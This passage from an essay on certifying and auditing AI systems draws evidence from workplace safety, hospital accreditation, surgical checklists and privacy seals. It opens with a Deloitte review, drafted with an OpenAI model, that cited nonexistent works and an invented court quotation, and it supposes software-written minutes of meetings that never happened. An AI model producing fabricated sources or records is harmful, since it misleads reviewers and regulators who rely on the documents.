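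An Australian case shows how errors can get past reviewers. In 2025, the government published a review by Deloitte of the automated system it used to penalise jobseekers who missed their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney academic who knew the subject, found that the review cited works that didn't exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Neither Deloitte's checks nor the department's had caught these errors. Deloitte corrected the review, disclosed that it had used an OpenAI model and agreed to repay part of its fee of about A$440,000. One case can't show how often this happens, especially since undetected errors aren't counted.

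Newer models invent fewer sources, but fabricated records are a more serious problem. A model with a template and a list of managers can write convincing minutes for 12 monthly reviews that never took place. No reader could detect this from the text. They would have to ask the managers what they discussed or check whether the software changed afterwards.

Automated drafting also weakens honest documents as evidence. When people wrote risk registers by hand, a complete one showed that somebody at the firm had spent at least an afternoon thinking about risks, but now it shows only that somebody asked software to write it. Auditors can use the same technology to compare thousands of log entries with the firm's policies. They would still need human reviewers, because software and people miss different things, as they did when scoring Stanford's transparency index.

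### What checklists are good for

Checklists can still be useful. Michael Madaio and colleagues made a strong case for them in 2020, after designing a fairness checklist with 48 people who worked on AI products. Many of these practitioners described fairness work as improvised and dependent on individuals who cared enough to raise it. They thought a checklist could make this work a normal part of the job.

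A checklist can prompt a question that would otherwise come up too late, such as who might be missing from the training data. It also gives a junior employee grounds to object. An engineer at the ranking firm who is uneasy about a launch can point out that nobody has completed the test for age bias. The engineer is then asking the firm to follow its own rules rather than asking for a favour, and a manager who refuses has to do so openly.

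Practitioners in a study by Madaio and colleagues worried that people would rush through a fairness checklist, or treat fairness as something a team could finish. The researchers therefore wanted the checklist to fit into existing work and start discussions rather than collect yes-or-no answers. They studied what practitioners wanted and didn't test whether products became fairer. Surgical checklists have been tested much more, but those results may not apply to AI fairness, because an operating team uses its list beside the patient and can quickly see if something goes wrong.

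A checklist probably works best when nobody outside the team scores it. If a certifier awards points for completed items, an engineer who raises an awkward question could lower the firm's score. The ranking firm could keep its engineers' checklist private and let auditors assess the firm by other means.

### Countermeasures and what they cost

Auditors have several ways to make box-ticking harder, and firms can find a way around each of them.

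| Countermeasure | How it would work at the ranking firm | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Ask reviewers separately about the last ranking they changed | Takes staff time, and managers can coach people |
| Surprise sampling | Choose past challenges at random and repeat the reviews | Exposes applicants' private data to another party |
| Outcome data | Ask rejected applicants what they knew | Employers must help, and many applicants won't reply |
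| Rotating indicators | Test explanations one year and the effect of postcodes the next | Makes scores from different years hard to compare |
| Appeal routes | Let applicants take an ignored challenge to an outside body | Useless to people who don't know that software ranked them |
| Penalties | Withdraw the certificate if records are false | Gives firms a stronger reason to hide problems |

A small sample can reveal a lot if the auditor chooses it. Suppose a firm handled 400 challenges last year, and in 40 of them the reviewer just clicked through in ten seconds. An auditor who picks 20 at random has almost a 90% chance of including at least one of the 40. If only eight of the 400 were bad, the chance falls to about a third, so sampling is much better at finding habits than rare lapses. If the firm picks the 20, the auditor may find no bad reviews in either case.

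Rotation works like an exam. The certifier can publish all 50 questions but keep secret which ten it will examine this year, so a firm has to prepare for all of them. A firm that neglects five of the 50 has about a 69% chance of being examined on at least one of those five. A few core questions should stay the same every year so that people can tell whether the firm is improving.

Appeals can reveal problems that no auditor thought to look for, but New York's hotline shows that someone also has to test the appeals process, for instance by submitting a few made-up appeals each year. The certifier should also investigate if there are no appeals at all.

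A penalty deters only if firms expect to face it. If an employer saves $50,000 a year by ignoring Local Law 144, the maximum annual fine for one violation outweighs the saving only when the chance of paying it exceeds about 9%. Raising the fine would be cheaper for the city than hiring more inspectors, but a very large fine for a small employer's late notice would be unfair, and officials might hesitate to impose it.

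Penalties also have to target the right conduct. In New York, an employer that publishes a bad audit result risks a lawsuit, while one that publishes nothing will probably face no action. The city could reverse this by imposing heavy fines for missing audits and giving employers that publish bad results a short period, perhaps six months, to fix their software before other regulators take action. Those regulators would have to agree to the delay. Applicants would have to keep their own right to sue during that period, so some employers would still choose not to publish.

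## What certification achieved in other industries

New York's law on hiring software is only a few years old, and employers have posted too few audits to show whether it made hiring fairer. By contrast, certifiers have inspected factories and hospitals for decades while governments and insurers counted injuries and deaths, so researchers can check whether the organisations that passed went on to have fewer of them.

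Comparing certified organisations with uncertified ones can overstate the effect of certification, because safer organisations may be more likely to apply. In an invented example, annual injuries per 1,000 workers fall from 40 to 24 at certified factories and from 50 to 40 at similar uncertified ones. The certified factories end up with an injury rate 40% lower than the others, but theirs was already 20% lower at the start. If their rate had fallen by 20%, as it did at the uncertified factories, it would have reached 32. Certification therefore explains at most the further drop from 32 to 24, which is a quarter.

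Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It removes differences that existed all along, but not a change that coincides with certification. If a factory hires a better safety director and applies for certification in the same year, a researcher could attribute the effect of the director's work to the certificate.

### Workplaces that were already safer

OHSAS 18001 was for years the main international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the newer ISO 45001 is based on it. OHSAS 18001 required an organisation to have certain procedures, as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI, but it set no limit on injuries.

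*Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) matched certified American workplaces with similar uncertified ones, using certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 and injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Workplaces that sought a certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. Certification then reduced their injury and illness cases by an estimated 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%.

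BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* (2022) puts the number of certified workplaces at roughly 300 and presents the result as conclusive proof. BSI sells certification, and its claim is too strong because researchers can match workplaces only on characteristics they can observe. The injury data are also incomplete. In testimony to Congress, David Michaels, a former head of the American workplace safety regulator, cited an official estimate that the survey behind the data captures between 40% and 70% of cases. This undercounting would exaggerate the benefit of certification only if certified workplaces began to record a smaller share of their injuries than others did, which firms might be tempted to do to protect their certificates.

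*Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024), a Danish study, compared 805 workplaces that adopted certified safety systems with 12,297 matched ones between 2010 and 2018. Two years before certification, the adopters already had a 14% lower risk of severe accidents. Three years after certification, their risk was 15% lower, so almost all of the gap existed beforehand. Safer workplaces may be more likely to apply, or workplaces may improve while they prepare for the audit. If preparation is the reason, certification deserves some of the credit, but the study can't show how much.

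A customer choosing a supplier only needs the certificate to identify safer workplaces, which it did in both countries. But a government that wants to make certification compulsory needs it to make workplaces safer, because a certificate that every firm must hold no longer separates careful firms from careless ones.

### Audit scores and injuries in Alberta

Research from Alberta, Canada, more directly addresses whether a good audit score means anything. Employers there can earn a Certificate of Recognition for their safety management by scoring at least 80% in an audit. Certified employers that also cut their claims can get up to 20% off their workers' compensation premiums, and large construction and oil companies require their contractors to have the certificate.

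*An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues, 2018) matched 14,377 certified firms with 11,338 uncertified ones and followed them from 2001 to 2015. Certification was associated with a 14% lower rate of lost-time injuries, which keep a worker at home beyond the day of the accident. The rate of disabling injuries, which also include cases where the worker stays on with modified duties, was only 3% lower, and that difference could be due to chance.

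Part of the gain seems to have come from how firms handled injuries after they happened. Between 2001 and 2005, injuries that led to modified duties without lost time were 47% more frequent than the comparison firms' record would predict. Modified duties may help an injured person recover, but they also protect the firm's discount, and counting only lost-time injuries would overestimate the improvement in safety. The figures for 2011 to 2015 are more convincing, with lost-time injuries 21% lower and disabling injuries 13% lower.

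McLeod and colleagues then compared certified firms with each other. Larger firms had hired an outside auditor. Firms with up to ten employees had assessed themselves with a shorter questionnaire, which a certifying body then reviewed. The table gives each group's rate of lost-time injuries relative to firms that scored 100:

| Audit score | Externally audited firms | Self-assessed small firms |
|---|---|---|
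| 100 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 95–99 | 1.16 | 0.88 |
| 90–94 | 1.30 | 0.92 |
| 85–89 | 1.28 | 1.03 |
| 80–84 | 1.43 | 0.88 |

Among externally audited firms, those that barely passed had 43% more lost-time injuries than those with full marks. The differences in the middle rows are in the same direction but small enough to be due to chance. Among self-assessed firms, the score did not help predict injuries, and almost half of the audit scores were 100%.

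The self-assessed firms were also tiny and answered fewer questions, so the data can't show whether self-assessment itself undermined the audit. The result is still a reason for caution about self-assessed AI schemes such as MISSION KI's quality standard.

Certification worked better in some industries than in others. In Alberta, lost-time injuries were 25% lower in manufacturing, with no clear gain in oil and gas. Macpherson and colleagues compared 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 similar ones and found 28% fewer lost-time injuries than expected. The gains were clearest in larger construction firms, and there were none outside construction. They caution that the firms may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. *Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'* (2020), a review of research on OHSAS 18001, also concludes that such systems succeed only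 in certain circumstances.

McLeod and colleagues suggest that manufacturing did best because a factory changes little from month to month, so an auditor who visits once sees what workers do all year. In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 American manufacturers and found larger gains where operations were complex and tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one place quickly affects others. Both can be true, since a complex production line can run the same way every day.

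### A quality standard and its side effects

*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) looked at nearly 1,000 Californian companies and compared those that adopted ISO 9001, a quality management standard, with a matched group that didn't. Adopters were much more likely to survive, and their sales, employment and pay grew faster. Their injury rates, which the standard does not target, fell slightly, but the total cost of their injuries did not.

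The main doubt is again whether well-run or growing companies were more likely to adopt the standard, since a company may seek a certificate because it has just won a large customer. *From Quality Control to Labor Protection* reports a similarly small relationship across 92 countries, where 1% more ISO 9001 certificates was associated with a 0.04% lower injury rate. These figures are national totals, so they can't show whether the certified firms themselves became safer.

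### Hospitals that passed inspection

American hospitals can qualify for payment from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, through accreditation by a private body, usually the Joint Commission, or through a state review. In 2018, Lam and colleagues compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 that had chosen state review, using the records of 4.2 million patients aged 65 and over.

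Death rates differed little between accredited and state-reviewed hospitals. Healthcare Dive reported that 10.2% of patients with common medical conditions died within 30 days at accredited hospitals, compared with 10.6% at state-reviewed ones. For surgical patients, the rate was 2.4% at both. Preventing four deaths per 1,000 medical patients would be a substantial achievement, but accreditation may not have caused the difference. Ashish Jha, one of the researchers, pointed out that big, wealthy hospitals are more likely to be accredited (quoted in Advisory Board, 2018), and such hospitals would be expected to do better anyway.

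State inspectors also reviewed the hospitals in the comparison group, so the study can show that private accreditation adds little to state review, but not how hospitals would perform without any inspection.

Pellegrini (2019) replied that researchers should judge accreditation by the outcomes it is designed to improve, and cited a count in which 135 of 170 statistical studies favoured accreditation or certification. The first point is reasonable, although survival isn't among those outcomes and many patients would expect it to be. The count is less persuasive because it gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones, and researchers who find no effect may struggle to publish.

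Studies of patients' health are more divided. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare* (2021) reviewed 24 studies of patient outcomes, of which 15 found a benefit and five found none. Some of the 15 found lower mortality in hospitals that met the standards more fully, much as Alberta's better-scoring firms had fewer injuries. *Hospital accreditation in Mexico fails to improve the quality of healthcare* (2024) reports no significant overall improvement and a possible rise in deaths. The hospitals may have started to receive sicker patients after accreditation, but deaths rose even among heart attack patients, who are all seriously ill.

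Inspections themselves may have a brief effect. The Joint Commission inspects hospitals unannounced, so they can't choose easier patients for that week. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) used this as a natural experiment and found that 7.03% of patients admitted during an inspection died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after. The difference is tiny for any one patient, but it suggests that staff work more carefully while someone is watching, so an auditor's visit may show an organisation at its best.

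### The surgical checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist is one of the best-known safety procedures. It has 19 items, which a team goes through aloud before, during and after an operation. Haynes and colleagues reported its first trial in 2009, and hospitals around the world soon adopted it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) examined what happened when a whole province did so under a government policy, in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*.

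| | First trial (2009) | Ontario (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in one province |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,360 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11%, then 7% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

Both studies compared patients before and after hospitals introduced the checklist, without a separate control group. Deaths fell by almost half in the trial, but in Ontario, Urbach and colleagues found no significant improvement in any surgical outcome.

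Perhaps Ontario's surgeons didn't really use the checklist. Hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but Lucian Leape, a patient safety researcher at Harvard, wrote in an editorial that this was unlikely (summarised in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists in Ontario for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, and found that teams went through the checklist inconsistently and often wrongly recorded it as complete. Urbach was one of the researchers, so this explanation doesn't come only from people defending the checklist.

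Ontario's hospitals may also have had less room to improve. In the first trial, deaths fell most clearly at the four hospitals in poorer countries, from 2.1% to 1.0%. At the four in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be due to chance. A study of a large Chilean hospital, *World Health Organization (WHO) surgical safety checklist implementation*, found almost 30% lower odds of death and suggests the same explanation for Ontario's result.

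The trial may also have exaggerated the benefit. Its teams knew that researchers were observing them, and Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* describes a debate about whether the checklist itself or the change in culture that came with it saved lives. However, some Canadian doctors who had promoted the checklist objected to Urbach's methods in an article published by Longwoods. The Ontario study covered only three months on either side of the change, and its margin of error is consistent with a reduction in deaths of up to about 20%, though not with one close to the trial's result.

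Later research supports the view that use matters. In 2015, Haugen and colleagues reported a trial at two Norwegian hospitals that introduced the checklist to different specialties in random order, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Berry, Edmondson and colleagues (2017), in *Proceedings from the 10th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, describe a voluntary twelve-part programme in South Carolina to help surgical teams change how they worked. Deaths after surgery fell from 3.4% to 2.8% at the 14 hospitals that completed it, and didn't fall at the others. Because those 14 chose to join and finished the programme, they may have been better hospitals to begin with.

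Imperfect use of the checklist seems to explain much of Ontario's disappointing results, though probably not all of them. Even when a rule requires a nurse to tick a box before every operation, it can't ensure that the surgeon stops and listens.

### Polluters and dubious websites

When the worst organisations have the most to gain from a certification mark, they may be the most likely to seek it. In 1984, a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the chemical industry's reputation collapsed. The American industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that all its members had to adopt. In its first years, the programme did not require outside audits and had no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

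King and Lenox (2000) compared members' plants with other firms' plants in the same industries, using official data on toxic emissions from about 3,600 facilities between 1987 and 1996. Members polluted more than non-members for their size and industry, and then improved more slowly. The slower improvement reflects especially badly on the programme because dirtier plants usually have more easy improvements available. The main weaknesses of the comparison are that members may have made different products, whose pollution is harder to reduce, and that companies estimated their own emissions.

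A later study by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), which tried to correct for firms' reasons for joining, estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants. Yet the same researchers found in a separate study that membership greatly reduced accidents. An explosion destroys a company's own plant and can ruin its reputation, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. Members may have followed only the codes that served their own interests. The ranking firm has a similar reason to put preventing leaks of employers' data ahead of giving explanations to rejected applicants.

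Privacy seals for websites are an even clearer case. TRUSTe sold a seal that sites could display to reassure visitors. Benjamin Edelman checked certified sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested several hundred thousand sites for problems such as spam and malicious downloads. About 5.4% of the sites with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of all the sites tested, so a visitor who relied on the seal more than doubled the risk of choosing an untrustworthy one.

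The seal presumably attracted dubious sites rather than making sites dishonest. A dubious site gains more from looking respectable than a well-known shop does, and TRUSTe's requirements were weak enough for dubious sites to meet. Sites with a stricter seal from a competitor, BBBOnline, were somewhat more trustworthy than average, so seals don't inevitably attract dubious sites. TRUSTe could object that SiteAdvisor, which Edelman had advised, tested for things TRUSTe's seal never covered. In 2014, TRUSTe settled Federal Trade Commission charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised.

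### Good injury figures at Texas City

Even an accurate outcome indicator can mislead if it measures the wrong harm. On 23 March 2005, workers at BP's refinery in Texas City were restarting a unit when they overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. A faulty instrument showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed through an old vent system that opened into the air, formed a cloud of vapour and exploded. The explosion killed 15 people, who were working in and around temporary trailers nearby, and injured 180.

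The refinery's injury rate, the usual measure of safety, had been falling. In 2004, it was the lowest in the refinery's history and about a third of the average for American refineries, although three workers died there that year. The rate mostly reflected common accidents such as falls and cuts. Precautions against those, such as gloves and handrails, don't prevent a tower from overflowing.

BP appointed a panel led by former US Secretary of State James Baker to examine its five American refineries. In 2007, the panel concluded that BP had mistaken improving injury rates for evidence of good process safety, which means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. It recommended tracking warning signs as well as accidents. A refinery can count small leaks, overdue inspections and failed alarms, which are common enough to reveal a trend before a fatal accident.

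AI companies could make BP's mistake. The ranking firm might report fewer complaints from recruiters every month, then release an update that silently puts every applicant with an unfamiliar CV format last. To catch such faults early, it would need to count near misses, such as faulty updates that its tests stopped just before release.

### What accompanied real gains

The more successful schemes had several conditions in common, and AI certification shares only some of them. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time, so the evidence for each comes mostly from comparing different schemes.

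| Condition | Evidence from other industries | How far it holds for AI |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider carries out the audit | Scores tracked injuries in Alberta's externally audited firms, but not in self-assessed ones | It holds for ISO/IEC 42001, but providers of hiring software assess themselves under the EU's AI Act |
| The standard targets the harm | Injuries fell more with OHSAS 18001 than with ISO 9001 | Many standards cover management in general |
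| Staff use the procedure in their daily work | The checklist did better where hospitals trained their teams | Firms can arrange it, but it takes time |
| Careless members lose something | Responsible Care had no real penalties, and members lagged behind | Certifiers can withdraw certificates, but voluntary pledges often have no penalty |
| The work changes slowly | Manufacturers in Alberta gained most | It rarely holds |
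| Somebody else records the harm | Insurers and health authorities held the data | It holds for few harms |

The last two conditions are the hardest to meet. An Albertan certificate lasts three years, and a factory may use the same machines throughout. If the ranking firm updates its model every week, it will release about 150 versions in that time. An audit of its procedures could remain relevant only if the firm applies them to every update.

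A worker who breaks an arm files a claim because the insurer will pay, and researchers can use the record years later. There is no such record for a qualified job applicant whom hiring software ranks low, because the applicant has nothing to claim. Public databases of AI incidents depend heavily on news reports, which cover famous companies more than others. A researcher who compared those incidents with certificates might find that certified companies do worse, only because large companies are more likely both to seek certification and to attract journalists.

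New reporting duties should help a little. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, including hiring software, to report serious incidents. Under the Act, these include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a ranking model that discriminates by age could qualify. But someone would first have to notice the discrimination, and a provider that noticed it would have to report itself.
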